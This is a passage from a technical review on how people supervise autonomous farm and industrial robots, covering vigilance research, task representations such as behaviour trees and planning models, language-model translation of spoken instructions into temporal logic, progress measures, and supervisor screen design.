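Drivers who supervise partly automated cars provide another comparison, although they sit inside the machine and must be ready to take over quickly. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, set out to combine earlier studies because the findings of those studies were mixed. Some had found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, and some had found that workload was about the same as in manual driving.

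It therefore seems reasonable to expect the older problems to appear in robot supervision, but not to assume that the same numbers apply. Mackworth's work, for example, does not establish that a vineyard supervisor stays reliable for 30 minutes and then becomes unreliable.

### Which remedies help the person watching?

Breaks have the best direct evidence for reducing the decline in vigilance. According to *The vigilance decrement*, Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could reduce or eliminate the decline. Telling people how well they were doing also helped, but urging them to pay more attention had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, people who had a 30-second interruption every five minutes showed a much smaller decline than people who had none.

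Short breaks may suit robot supervisors better than frequent changes of shift. A new supervisor arrives rested but has to learn what each robot has done, and Bainbridge's plant operators needed up to half an hour to do something similar. A supervisor who looks away for 30 seconds keeps most of that knowledge. The laboratory results do not show how long a supervisor should keep watch at a stretch on a farm, where faults are rarer and the supervisor probably has other work.

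Some evidence also supports giving the supervisor an active task that involves the robot's work. The experiment by Endsley and Kiris suggests that people stay more aware when they keep some control over decisions. A vineyard supervisor could choose the next row, or decide what to do with bunches that the robot could not classify. Filling in a log is less promising because, as Bainbridge points out, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An unrelated task could make monitoring worse, since people in the complacency experiments monitored poorly when they had other work to do by hand.

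Planting test failures at a steady rate might not make people more watchful. People watched better when a computer's reliability varied, but no better when it consistently missed more faults than when it missed fewer, so the unpredictability seems to have helped. *The vigilance decrement* describes another experiment, in which Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of displays that contained a signal from 2% to 36%. When signals were more common, people caught more of them but also gave more false alarms. On a farm, each false alarm could mean stopping a robot that was working properly.

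Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because its operator would stop trusting it. A safer version would leave the robot working normally and occasionally insert a marked recording of an old fault into the supervisor's video. The software would have to remove the recording from the work record immediately afterwards, and the supervisor would need a way to tell a test from a real emergency before acting on it. Such tests could at least measure whether the supervisor is watching. In a separate experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants later reported only 25–50% of the small deviations planted in tasks that the computer was doing for them. However, the researchers had deliberately avoided encouraging participants to look for deviations.

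Regular manual practice plausibly helps, but there is little direct evidence for it. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator if that was impractical. A simple simulator can teach operators how a process generally behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, though trainers can still give operators unfamiliar problems to solve.

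In the same experiment with planted deviations, Parasuraman and colleagues had 24 young adults alternate between ten-minute periods of manual and automated work. They found no lasting loss of performance when participants returned to manual control. This suggests that short periods of automation do little harm, but it does not show that a few minutes of practice would preserve a skill through months of supervision. The researchers left open what happens after longer periods of automation.

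Robot supervisors also need to practise getting the robot working again after it stops. Picking grapes by hand may help them recognise a ripe bunch, but it will not teach them to free a jammed gripper or restart a half-finished row. They could rehearse these recoveries on a quiet day, with the robot stopped at a point they did not choose, using only its record to work out what it had done.

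## How can a robot represent its work so that people can read its progress?

A progress report is limited by the data the robot's software stores. If a harvesting robot's software stores only whether the robot is driving, cutting or waiting, the supervisor's screen cannot show which bunches the robot skipped.

Roboticists mainly represent a robot's work with state machines, Petri nets, behaviour trees and planning models. All four make the active task fairly easy to find, but they differ in how well they show what is pending. None keeps a full history unless the software also writes a log.

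### State machines

A state machine is a set of states, such as "drive to the next vine" and "cut the bunch", joined by arrows that show which state can follow which. The robot is in one state at a time, and an event such as "the bunch is ripe" moves it along an arrow. If the states form a simple chain, the current state alone shows how far the work has progressed, such as "step four of nine" on a production line.

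According to *On the programming effort required to generate Behavior Trees* (2022), state machines have been successful in industry, where a robot repeats the same task in unchanging surroundings and rarely fails. State machines also suit a supervisor who wants to know what comes next. Iovino, Förster and colleagues point out in *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (2024) that the arrows leaving a state show every action that could follow.

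A state machine diagram becomes much harder to read when the robot has to recover from faults. Iovino and colleagues drew a job in which a robot picks up an object and delivers it as a chain of five boxes and four arrows. To let the robot resume from the right point after a failure, they added a state that checks the situation and chooses the next step. The new diagram had six boxes and 18 arrows. A task that can interrupt all the others, such as recharging the battery, also needs an arrow from every other state. By their formula, a state machine with 20 states, five of which can interrupt any other, has 199 boxes and arrows.

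In a diagram like this, the current state no longer shows what the robot has already done. A robot that is driving to the next vine may have just cut a bunch, recharged its battery or given up on a jammed gripper. An engineer could add separate states to record what happened, but the state machine would then need one for every combination of results. Argenziano and colleagues reject state machines for complex activities because so many states are hard to design, maintain and check.

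### Petri nets

A Petri net can represent several things happening at once, which is useful in a vineyard with two robots. Its places stand for conditions, and its transitions stand for events. Tokens in the places show which conditions are currently true. A transition can fire when every place leading into it contains enough tokens. When it fires, it normally removes those tokens and puts new ones in the places that follow.

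In *Petri Net Plans*, Ziparo, Iocchi and colleagues (2008) built a language for robot plans on this idea. Each ordinary action has three places: ready to start, under way and finished. One token could show that the harvesting robot is cutting, while another shows that the support robot is driving to the warehouse. A "fork" splits one token into two for parallel work, and a "join" holds the plan until both tokens arrive. If the harvesting robot's token has reached the join and the support robot's has not, the supervisor can see that the harvesting robot is just waiting.

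Tokens can also represent quantities. A place could hold one token for each bunch in the box, and the call to the support robot could require forty of them. Engineers can use software to prove properties of the net. Kılınç Soylu, Akalin and Riveiro (2025), in *Using Petri Nets for Context-Adaptive Robot Explanations*, modelled a home robot that explains its errors to a person. They verified that the robot could never get stuck and that it would shut down only after trying to explain an error three times.

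They also describe an earlier system that used a Petri net to track people and robots working together. Cameras observed the person's actions, and the software updated the net to work out which steps were finished and which remained. This tracking is close to what a supervisor needs, but the net shows only the current position. In a Petri Net Plan, the "finished" place of one action is also the "ready" place of the next, so the token moves on as soon as the next action starts.

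Petri nets can also grow very large. *Simplification of Robotic System Model Analysis by Petri Net Meta-Model Property Transfer* (2024) gives a formula for the size of a layered net that models a robot's subsystems in detail. By that formula, a behaviour with two inputs and two outputs needs about 64 places, and one with eight inputs and two outputs needs about 860. Designers can make a net smaller by using different types of token, known as colours, to represent different robots, as Steccanella, Farinelli and colleagues (2017) do in *Coloured petri net plans for cooperative multi-robot systems*. But designers still have to set out the permitted behaviour in advance, which Argenziano and colleagues consider too restrictive for a farm where people make up new jobs as they go.

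### Behaviour trees

A behaviour tree is a branching diagram of tasks and conditions. The software repeatedly sends a signal, called a tick, from the root down the branches, and each node that receives it returns "running", "success" or "failure". A sequence node runs its branches in order and succeeds only if all of them do. A fallback node tries its branches in order until one succeeds.

In an article for *ERCIM News*, Behery, Brauner and colleagues describe a behavior tree for an assembly robot. The leftmost branch checks that the robot has not collided with anything and that its battery is not empty. The other branches pick up a screw and place it in a clear hole. Each tick starts again at the root, so a low battery can interrupt the work without an arrow from every other task to the battery check.

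A behavior tree can be larger or smaller than a state machine for the same job. Using the formulas of Iovino and colleagues, a job with four actions takes 27 boxes and lines as a tree and 24 as a state machine that can recover from faults. The tree is generally smaller once at least two tasks can interrupt all the others. With 20 actions and five such tasks, the tree has 139 boxes and lines and the state machine has 199. A supervisor can also collapse a whole branch of the tree into one box.

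Some software colours the tree while the robot works, showing the running task in yellow, successful ones in green and failed ones in red. However, green does not always mean that the robot did the work. For example, if a vineyard worker picks the last bunch by hand, the condition "no ripe bunches left" becomes true, and the robot skips the task.

An inspection robot in *Generalized Behavior Framework for Mobile Robots Teaming With Humans in Harsh Environments* (2022) shows a more serious problem. The robot drives to a surface, cleans it if necessary and then scans it. If the surface needs no cleaning, the cleaning branch returns "failure", and a special node changes this to "success" so that the job can continue. A supervisor who sees green on that node cannot tell whether the robot cleaned the surface. As described, the node would also turn green if the robot tried and failed to clean the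 surface.

Trees are also harder to predict, because any tick can move the robot to a different branch. Iovino and colleagues expect operators to need more training to follow a tree than a state machine, but they did not test this.

Han, Giger and colleagues (2020) address another problem in *Building The Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees*. Programmers can nest tasks so deeply that the tree explains the work poorly. Their robot collects parts for a gearbox, and picking up a screw is enough to take the tree down to its eighth level. They simplify the tree into a goal, subgoals, steps and actions, leaving out nodes that only control retries or repeat the name of another node. The software can then answer "What are you doing?" with the name of the running node, and "Why?" with the name of a step above it.

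These answers depend on programmers naming the nodes sensibly and on the robot correctly detecting what it has done. Han and colleagues note that two gearbox parts can look similar to the robot's sensors. If the robot picks up the wrong one, the tree will still record a success.

### Planning models

With a planning model, an engineer describes what each action requires and what it changes, and software called a planner works out the order of the tasks. With the other three structures, the engineer usually sets that order. The model describes the world using fluents, which are facts that can change over time, such as "the box is full". For example, cutting might require the robot to be at a ripe bunch and have room in its box, and afterwards the bunch is no longer on the vine.

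When a robot's goal is a set of conditions, its pending work is easy to define as whatever would make the unmet conditions true. Argenziano and colleagues note that a person could follow the robot's progress by comparing its current state with the goal, but they think this is too complicated for a farmer working alongside it.

When an action has only one possible result, the planner can return a list of steps. Inspecting a bunch has three possible results, so the planner returns a policy. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021) defines a policy as a partial function that assigns actions to states where the goal is not yet met. The function is partial because it can leave out some states, such as those the robot will never reach.

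A "strong" policy reaches the goal whatever happens. A "strong-cyclic" policy can include loops, such as photographing a bunch again if the first picture is unclear, provided that the goal always remains reachable. It is certain to finish only under the assumption of "fairness", which roughly means that every possible result of an action will eventually occur if the robot keeps repeating it. This assumption is reasonable if a passing shadow spoiled the picture, but not if the lens is dirty. In that case, the robot could keep photographing the same bunch indefinitely while its status remains "inspecting".

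The vineyard system uses a planner called PRP, which produces strong-cyclic policies. *PRP Rebooted* (2023) proves that its successor, PR2, will eventually find a strong-cyclic policy whenever one exists. *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT* (2018) explains that each rule in a PRP policy can mention only the facts that matter, so the policy may be exponentially smaller than a list of every situation. For example, the rule "If the bunch is ripe and the box has room, cut the bunch" covers thousands of situations and is easy to read.

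However, *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) describes policies of this kind as "memory-less" because the next action depends only on the current state. Two robots following such a policy will do the same thing next if they are in the same state, even if their earlier work was very different. A supervisor who wants to know what a robot did earlier needs a log that records each action, its result and the time.

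### From a spoken instruction to a finished plan

Argenziano and colleagues chose a planning model so that farmers could define new jobs in ordinary speech while the robot remained limited to actions it can perform. In their example, a farmer tells the robot to call the support robot immediately after every visit to line 1, a row of vines, and at no other time.

Speech recognition turns the instruction into text. A tool called Lang2LTL then translates the text into temporal logic, a formal language for rules about order and time. The researchers adapted the tool, which was built for navigation commands, so that it could also handle actions and conditions. It works in three stages:

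1. The language model GPT-3.5 finds the phrases that refer to things in the vineyard, such as "line 1" and "call the support robot".
2. The tool replaces these phrases with letters, and a specially trained GPT model translates the rest of the sentence. The result is G(b ⇔ Xa), where b is the visit to line 1 and a is the call.
3. The tool replaces each letter with the symbol from the planning model whose description is closest in meaning to the original phrase. This gives G(robot_at_loc_l1 ⇔ X(call_support)).

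G means "always", X means "next" and ⇔ means "if and only if". The formula requires that, at every step, the robot is at line 1 if and only if it calls the support robot at the next step. For example, the robot must call at step 6 if it is at line 1 at step 5, and must not call at step 6 otherwise.

A third operator, F, means "eventually". The formula G(b → Fa) would require only that the robot calls at some point after each visit. The robot could pick two more rows first and still obey the rule.

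Even the correct-looking formula may be stricter than the farmer intended. The robot can be at line 1 for many steps, although "visiting" line 1 sounds like a single event. Taken literally, the formula requires another call if the robot is still at line 1 when it makes the first one. The robot also cannot finish the job at line 1, because there would be no next step in which to call. Whether this matters depends on how the planning model represents the call.

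The formula then has to become a goal that the planner can use. Planners usually expect a list of facts that should be true at the end, but this rule applies to the whole job. *FOND Planning for LTLf and PLTLf Goals* (2020) describes a tool called FOND4LTLf that solves this problem. It first uses a program called LTLf2DFA to convert the formula into a small state machine, then adds facts and actions to the planning model. The added facts track the machine's current state, which might be "line 1 visited, call due", so the goal can again be an ordinary list of facts.

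PRP returns a policy before the robot starts work. Another program, the task manager, carries out the actions and updates a store of facts about the vineyard. The policy and planning model also go to the language model that answers the farmer's questions.

### How often is the translation right?

Argenziano and colleagues tested the translation on just over 500 sentences. About 200 described navigation tasks, such as visiting places in a given order, and about 300 described general tasks that could also involve actions and conditions. With Lang2LTL's original prompt, 86% of the navigation formulas were correct but only 22% of the general ones were, mainly because the tool failed to recognise phrases about actions and conditions.

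The researchers then added 18 examples of general tasks to the prompt. When the examples covered 11 of the vineyard's 23 symbols, accuracy on general tasks rose to 77%. When they covered 18 symbols, it reached 88%, and navigation accuracy was almost unchanged at 85%. The researchers think 88% is about the limit without retraining the model that writes the formulas, because many of the remaining formulas were wrong even though the tool had identified every phrase correctly.

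One general instruction in eight was therefore still wrong, even though the test data were fairly tidy. GPT-3.5 had generated the sentences from descriptions of standard patterns, and the researchers had checked them. Farmers' instructions are likely to be more varied.

The hardest part of the translation may be different in other systems. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing systems handled the logic well but were far less accurate when they had to match phrases to real objects and actions. In one example, the software has to work out that a "long chair" is the object listed as a bench. The vineyard system made only a few errors of this kind, perhaps because it had just 23 symbols to choose from.

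Newer models are better but still make mistakes. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) compared two large cloud models with a small translator that runs on the robot. They counted a formula as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the intended one.

| Translator | Instructions to visit places, move objects and take photos | Formulas with unfamiliar structures | Commands for a mine rover |
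|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Small on-board translator | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |

The small translator matters for vineyards and mines with poor reception. On the rover commands, it took just over a second on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. It chooses from fixed options instead of writing text freely, so its output is always a valid formula, but a valid formula can still mean the wrong thing. Even the best model mistranslated about 17 of the 599 commands, and the rover's jobs include setting off explosives and leaving the blast zone in time.

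### What does a mistranslation do to later monitoring?

Suppose the farmer wants the robot to call the support robot right after line 1, but the translator writes "eventually" instead of "next". The planner then produces a correct policy for the wrong formula. The robot picks two more rows before calling, and its log shows that it met every requirement. Software that checks the robot against the same formula will not detect the error, so the supervisor could see "100% complete" even though the robot called later than the farmer wanted.

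It is best to catch this error before the robot starts, but people can't reliably do so by reading the formula. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people sets of temporal-logic rules for robots playing capture the flag. Participants chose from three answers to judge whether every plan that followed the rules would win, and were right only 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve the rules, so they did much worse on faulty rules than on sound ones. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better but were often overconfident.

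Neither replacing the symbols with English text nor drawing the rules as a tree made a significant difference. The task was harder than checking a translation, since participants had to think through every plan that the rules allowed. People with training, which a farmer lacks, can do better on a simpler task. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) tested students and researchers who already knew temporal logic, and Siu and colleagues report that these participants tended to do well when translating formulas into English.

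Examples might work better. To test software, English and colleagues provide two short sequences of events with each formula, one that obeys it and one that breaks it. A robot's screen could show a farmer a similar example, such as "The robot visits line 1, picks line 2, then calls the support robot. Is this allowed?" By answering no, the farmer would identify the error without having to read any logic.

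### Why the future is a tree

Even with a perfect translation, the robot's next steps depend on what it finds. Suppose three bunches remain in a row. The robot cuts each bunch if it is ripe, leaves it if it is unripe, and takes a close-up for a person to check later if it can't tell whether the bunch is ripe.

The policy needs only those three rules, but they lead to many possible futures. Each of the three bunches has three possible results, which makes 27 combinations (3 × 3 × 3). These can be drawn as a tree, with each combination as an end point. Once the robot has inspected the first bunch, only nine remain possible.

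A list of next steps can show only one path through this tree. To score their system's answers about the future, Argenziano and colleagues had to fix one result for each uncertain event and remove the other branches, which left a single path to compare the answers with.

The number of branches also doesn't show how likely a result is. At least one bunch is unreadable in 19 of the 27 futures, but if each bunch has a 10% chance of being unreadable, the chance of this happening is only 27%. The planning model lists possible results without probabilities, so a forecast needs other data, such as the results from neighbouring rows.

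If the robot kept photographing each unreadable bunch until it got a clear picture, the tree would have no fixed depth. The number of steps would have no maximum, so "percent of steps complete" would have no definite meaning.

### Three ways to compute "percent complete"

The same three bunches show how much a percentage depends on what the software counts. Suppose, with invented figures, that inspecting a bunch is one step and takes 10 seconds. A ripe bunch needs two more steps, cutting and boxing, which together take 20 seconds. An unreadable bunch needs one more step, a 10-second close-up. Each bunch has a 60% chance of being ripe, a 30% chance of being unripe and a 10% chance of being unreadable, so it takes 23 seconds on average.

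The table shows the robot's progress when it has finished with the first bunch.

| Measure | First bunch was ripe | First bunch was unripe |
|---|---|---|
| Steps done, out of all steps | 33–60% | 14–33% |
| Bunches finished, out of three | 33% | 33% |
| Time used, out of expected total time | 39% | 18% |

Counting steps gives only a range for the robot's progress because the total depends on bunches it has not yet inspected. After a ripe first bunch, the robot has done three steps. It has two left if the other two bunches are unripe and six if both are ripe. A display that shows a single percentage has to assume how many of the remaining bunches are ripe.

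Counting finished subgoals, here bunches, is steadier because the total is known. *Robustifying Long-term Human-Robot Collaboration through an Intent- and Progress-Aware Framework* (2024) uses a similar structure for assembling a toy car, with a graph of the assembly stages and their required order. Counting works well when people can see the finished parts for themselves, but less well when subgoals differ greatly in size, since fetching a screw for the gearbox kit would count as much as machining a large gear. The count can also hide unresolved work, because the display would read 100% after three bunches even if a person still had to check one of them.

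Expected remaining time is often the most useful figure for planning other work, but it can rise even when the robot is working normally. Suppose the first bunch was ripe and the robot is about to get the result for the second. It has used 40 seconds and expects to need another 36, so it is 53% done. If the second bunch is also ripe, the expected remaining time rises to 43 seconds and progress drops to 48%. A supervisor might think something had gone wrong, although the robot has only found another bunch to harvest. A full box would change the estimate much more, because the robot might have to wait several minutes for the support robot.

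For this row, a count of finished bunches, a count of unresolved ones and a range for the remaining time would be more useful than any single percentage. After a ripe first bunch, the robot could report "1 of 3 bunches finished, none to check, 20–60 seconds left if the box does not fill up".

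## What should the supervisor's screen show?

A supervisor's main screen should always show the robot's status, completed work and next planned step. Live video and recordings of earlier work should be available on demand, because they help people understand a problem but are a poor way to discover one. The evidence for this advice is thin. Two experiments compared a sprayer supervisor's screen with and without live video, and their results conflicted on whether video helps people catch faults.

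### Six displays for past, present and future

Most supervisor screens combine some of the displays in this table.

| Display | Mainly covers | Example from the vineyard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status indicators | Present | "Waiting for support robot" | Wrong if a sensor is wrong |
| Live video | Present | The gripper cutting a bunch | Somebody has to be looking |
| Map of completed work | Past | Vines coloured by result | Can look complete when the work is poor |
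| Task timeline | Past and future | Bunches finished so far, then the next rows | Later steps depend on what the robot finds |
| Three-dimensional model of planned motion | Future | The arm's path to the next bunch | Leaves out objects missing from the model |
| Replay | Past | The moment the robot skipped a bunch | Takes time to watch |

A map of completed work is only as accurate as the measurements used to make it, so a sprayer's map should use the flow through each nozzle as well as the route.

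If a step depends on what the robot finds, the timeline should show it with its condition ("call the support robot when the box is full") instead of at a made-up time.

### Status indicators

The simplest indicator shows what mode the robot is in. *An Open and Reconfigurable User Interface to Manage Complex ROS-based Robotic Systems* (Malvido Fresnillo, Perez Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes a web interface for industrial robots. A small status block in its side menu shows the robot's mode, such as idle, running or alarm, and whether the interface is still connected to the robot's software. Without the connection status, a supervisor could mistake a frozen screen for a stopped robot. The researchers adapted the interface to four industrial uses and report positive feedback.

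A one-word status is too little for a harvesting robot, though, because "idle" could mean that the robot is waiting or that it has broken down. "Waiting for support robot, 4 minutes" would make clear which it is and show whether the wait is getting too long.

### Does live video help people catch faults?

Panfilov and Mann (2018) summarise an experiment on whether a remote supervisor needs live video. Panfilov (2017) reports it in full in *Determining the Importance of Real-Time Visual Information for the Remote Supervision*. Seventeen people, five with farming experience, supervised a simulated sprayer on two screens. The left screen showed recorded footage from four cameras: a general view of the sprayer, a forward view from the end of the boom, and a close view of the nozzles on each side. The right screen showed a map of the field and readings such as speed, boom height and tank level.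 The layout resembled one that New Holland presented in 2016 with its autonomous tractor concept.

Each participant completed 24 trials of about two minutes, half with both screens and half with the indicators only. A trial contained five or six faults, which participants marked on paper forms. In the trials with video, some faults appeared only on the indicators and some on both screens. Others appeared only on video, to simulate a failed sensor.

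Participants did worse with video, giving 84.2% correct answers with both screens and 93.3% with only the indicators, a significant difference. With video, accuracy fell most on small gauges, such as fuel level and pump pressure, from 84.9% to 71.9%. Participants detected blocked nozzles almost as often with video (about 96% of the time) as without it (about 97%). Panfilov credits the design of the nozzle icons, which changed from a green circle to a red square. With a gauge, participants had to notice that a needle had moved into a red zone.

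An eye tracker recorded where participants looked. At the start, they divided their time about evenly between the two screens, but by the end they spent almost 70% of it on the indicators. Their glances at the video had also shortened to one or two seconds, and they mostly looked at the nozzle cameras.

When a fault appeared only on video, participants caught it 14.7% of the time. They noticed 35.3% of the blocked nozzles and 27% of the wrong speeds, but only 2.7% of the wrong boom heights, and they never noticed that the sprayer had left its path. One participant said that speed, path and boom height were hard to judge because the cameras were moving too.

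The 84.2% score appears to leave out these video-only faults, since it is almost exactly the average for the other two kinds. Video helped people catch about one in seven of the video-only faults, all of which they would have missed without it. But it also lowered their score by about nine percentage points on the faults that the indicators showed.

All 17 participants still wanted video, 14 of them on demand and three all the time. Just over 76% said that it improved their understanding of the machine, although only 53% felt more confident with it and 35% felt less confident.

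In *Assessment of Interface for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, Nunoo (2025) ran a similar comparison at the same university and found that people did better with video. Twenty people without farming experience each completed two ten-minute trials, with eight faults per trial. The main screen had indicators that turned from green to red, a notification bar and a forward view of the field. In one trial, extra screens on either side showed recorded video of the left and right booms. When participants noticed a fault, they clicked on the screen and chose its type from a list.

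| Measure | With boom video | Without boom video |
|---|---|---|
| Usability score, out of 100 | 80 | 64 |
| Faults identified correctly | 150 of 160 (94%) | 126 of 160 (79%) |
| Average response time | 3.00 seconds | 2.86 seconds |

The usability score comes from the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-question survey on which a score over 68 is above average. The differences in usability and accuracy were statistically significant, but the difference in response time was not. The significance test for accuracy treated all 320 answers as independent, although each person gave 16 of them, so it probably overstates how certain the result is.

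### How both results can be right

The two experiments probably tested different skills. Panfilov's participants had to find faults by scanning gauges, and a new fault appeared every 20 to 24 seconds on average. While they watched the video, they could miss a needle moving on the other screen. In Nunoo's experiment, a fault appeared only about every 75 seconds, and the red indicators and notification bar made it hard to miss. Participants had time to look at the boom before they chose an answer, and their score depended on choosing the right type of fault.

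The studies also used different screens for comparison. Nunoo's still had the forward view of the field, so the experiment tested the benefit of adding two views of the boom, while Panfilov compared four camera views with none. Panfilov's participants did worst on faults that appeared only on video, and Nunoo included no faults of this kind.

Neither researcher changed these features one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. Nunoo describes the improvement in accuracy as consistent with Panfilov and Mann. It is consistent with what participants in that earlier experiment said about video, but not with how well they performed with it.

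Together, the results suggest using indicators to find faults and video to examine them. This fits with the 75% of Nunoo's participants who preferred video on demand. However, supervisors can't rely on glancing at a video feed to notice a sensor failure. Prompting them to make a specific check might work better. For example, before the sprayer enters a new field, the screen could show each nozzle camera for a few seconds and prompt the supervisor to confirm that the spray looks even. Neither experiment tested this, but participants using video did best on blocked nozzles, and the prompt would direct the supervisor's attention to the nozzles.

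### Where the camera points

The position of a forward-facing camera determines how much ground the supervisor can see and how fast it moves down the screen. Folorunsho (2021), in *The influence of camera placement on the situation awareness*, uses a formula from earlier work by Tang and Mann on steering tractors:

speed on screen = height of the picture × speed of the machine ÷ length of ground in view

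Suppose a picture 200 mm tall shows 10 metres of ground. The ground moves down the screen at about 28 mm per second when the machine travels at 5 km/h, and at about 67 mm per second at 12 km/h. Tilting the camera further down shortens the stretch of ground in view, so objects cross the screen faster and the supervisor has less warning of them. Tang and Mann found that drivers steered worse as the speed on screen rose.

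Folorunsho filmed a bare field from an all-terrain vehicle moving at 5 km/h, with the camera at three heights (1.5, 1.75 and 2 metres) and three downward angles (20°, 30° and 40°). Twenty-six people, including five experienced sprayer operators, chose the view they preferred from every possible pair. They then watched longer clips with frisbees scattered on the soil, and rated how hard it was to spot each frisbee and recognise the symbol painted on it.

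Participants preferred 30° at every height. The groups' average ratings for the difficulty of spotting frisbees, from 1 (easy) to 4 (hard), were 1.0 to 1.6 at 30° and 2.4 to 3.2 at 40°. But the thesis abstract reports no significant difference in difficulty between the angles. Height mattered less than angle. Folorunsho concludes that people preferred 1.5 metres, which did slightly better on average across the three angles, but the most popular view was from 2 metres at 30°.

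These results are a reasonable starting point for a slow machine. They are less useful for a sprayer working at 12 km/h. The ground would move down the screen more than twice as fast as in the clips, so a shallower angle might work better. Folorunsho also asked people how difficult the task felt but did not count the frisbees they found. Panfilov's participants liked having video that made them less accurate, so a popular camera angle may not be the one that helps people notice the most.

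### How late the picture arrives

Live video always reaches the supervisor with some delay. Green (2021), in *Measurement of latency during real-time video transmission for remote supervision*, sent video from a field vehicle to a nearby viewer by radio and over a mobile network. A small computer on the vehicle added a barcode with the current time to the video so that the delay could be calculated. According to Nunoo's summary, the delay rose markedly with video resolution. At higher resolutions, the mobile network was faster than radio in places with good coverage.

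A sprayer travelling at 12 km/h covers 3.3 metres during each second of delay. This matters a great deal when a supervisor is deciding whether to stop the machine for an obstacle, but hardly at all when they are checking for a blocked nozzle. It may therefore make sense to send the forward view at a low resolution to reduce its delay, and the nozzle views at a higher one. The screen should also show how old each picture is, because a supervisor could mistake a frozen image of an empty field for a live view of a clear path.

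### A bolting robot's screen, step by step

The bolting robot built by Pagliara and colleagues shows how several displays can work together in an industrial job. It joins two pipes by tightening the single bolt on a clamp, in six steps:

1. The robot moves close to the bolt.
2. A vision system identifies the bolt's position.
3. The robot fits its driver onto the bolt.
4. The driver tightens the bolt to a set torque.
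5. The driver turns back slightly to release its grip.
6. The robot withdraws.

After each step, the robot waits for the operator to check the result and decide whether to continue or repeat the step.

Before the robot approaches the bolt, fits the driver or withdraws, the operator can plan the movement and rehearse it in a three-dimensional model of the robot and its surroundings. The software sends the movement to the robot only afterwards. The operator sees the path the arm is going to take, which is a much more exact forecast than the vineyard robot's policy could give. But if the vision system has put the bolt in the wrong place, the model can't show the error.

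While the robot moves, the model shows the current position of every joint, and a camera near the tool shows the bolt up close. Other panels show the state of the job, and live graphs show contact force and tightening torque. The torque graph is essential because a half-tightened bolt can look the same on camera as a fully tightened one.

If something goes wrong, the operator can stop the robot. The software then returns the robot to the last known safe state, and the operator either repeats the step or takes over by hand. To take over, the operator lines up a handheld stylus with the robot's tool. The robot then follows the stylus, which pushes back against the operator's hand when the tool meets resistance. Across 20 trials, the operator took between 3 and 10 seconds to stop the robot and gain manual control.

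Pagliara and colleagues tested two faults that required a takeover. In one, the software had the bolt's position wrong by about 4 cm. They assumed the operator had approved this position by mistake and would notice the error only when the camera showed the driver heading for the wrong place. The operator stopped the robot and fitted the driver by hand. The test shows that an operator can recover from such an error, but because the researchers had planned the interruption, it doesn't show how often people would notice one.

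In the other test, the motor that turns the bolt had failed, so the operator had to tighten the bolt by moving the whole arm. The arm could not turn far enough in one go, so the operator kept refitting the driver and turning it a little more, using the torque display to judge when the bolt was tight. This worked in 19 of the 20 trials. In the remaining trial, one part of the arm hit another and the operator did not realise, although the screen showed the arm's full posture.

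Pagliara and colleagues expect training to reduce this kind of mistake more than extra displays would. They tested only one experienced operator and saw one collision, so it is too early to tell whether they are right. The operator had good reason to concentrate on the bolt and the torque, as Panfilov's participants did to watch the largest gauges. An alert when two parts of the arm come too close might work better than asking the operator to watch everything.

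The paper describes the interface as improving situation awareness, but the researchers did not measure what the operator knew. They use "awareness" to mean that the interface makes the relevant information available. This is a weaker claim than saying the operator notices the information. In the collision, the information was on the screen and the operator still missed it.

The operator's approval covers only what the instruments and camera show. A joint can reach the right torque and still fail the facility's post-maintenance leak test. The screen should therefore show "tightened to target torque" at this point, and "joint accepted" only after the joint passes that test.

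The display is still a clear improvement on a robot that only calls for help. Pagliara and colleagues describe another system that recognised five kinds of bolting failure with no errors on its test parts. For four of the five, its only response was to request human assistance, and its developers did not specify an interface for providing it.

The supervisor of a harvesting robot could approve each row after looking at the planned route and the list of bunches the robot left for somebody to check. Approving every step would not suit a robot that cuts a bunch every ten seconds.

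### Summaries for several machines

A supervisor of five machines can't study a full set of gauges for each one. *Exploring the Concept of Goal-Oriented Human-Machine Interface Design* (2025), from TU Dresden, describes a screen for people who monitor several highly automated combine harvesters. It organises information around goals such as productivity and efficiency, whereas conventional screens organise it by machine function. The screen summarises the machine data in a few high-level performance indicators, and the operator can open each one to see the details behind it and adjust the machine.

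A conventional screen might show the speed of a harvester's fan, while a goal-oriented one might show how much grain the machine is losing, with the fan speed one level down as a possible cause. This should help a supervisor who has been busy with another machine, because they can see whether anything is wrong before they try to work out why.

The researchers observed experienced and novice operators using a working prototype, and measured how useful and usable the operators found it. They warn that a screen organised in an unfamiliar way could make people perform worse at first, and that the screen has to match how operators already think about harvesting.

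Summaries can also hide faults. If one of a sprayer's 48 nozzles is blocked, an overall score of "98% of nozzles working" looks healthy. For faults like this, the top level should show the worst reading as well as the average.

### Replaying what the robot did

A replay can show why a robot did something after the evidence has gone. Han, Williams and Yanco (2022), in *Mixed-Reality Robot Behavior Replay*, built a system for a mobile robot that collects gearbox parts. The robot's job is structured as a behaviour tree, which makes it easy to separate one task from the next. While a chosen task runs, the software saves the robot's movement commands and sensor data in a database. To explain the task later, the robot repeats the movement while a projector marks what the robot had detected during the original task.

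In one example, the robot had mistaken a piece of torn wood for a gearbox part and picked it up. In the replay, the arm reaches out again and a patch of green light marks the object it had grasped. In another example, yellow light marks an obstacle that is no longer there, which explains why the robot took a detour.

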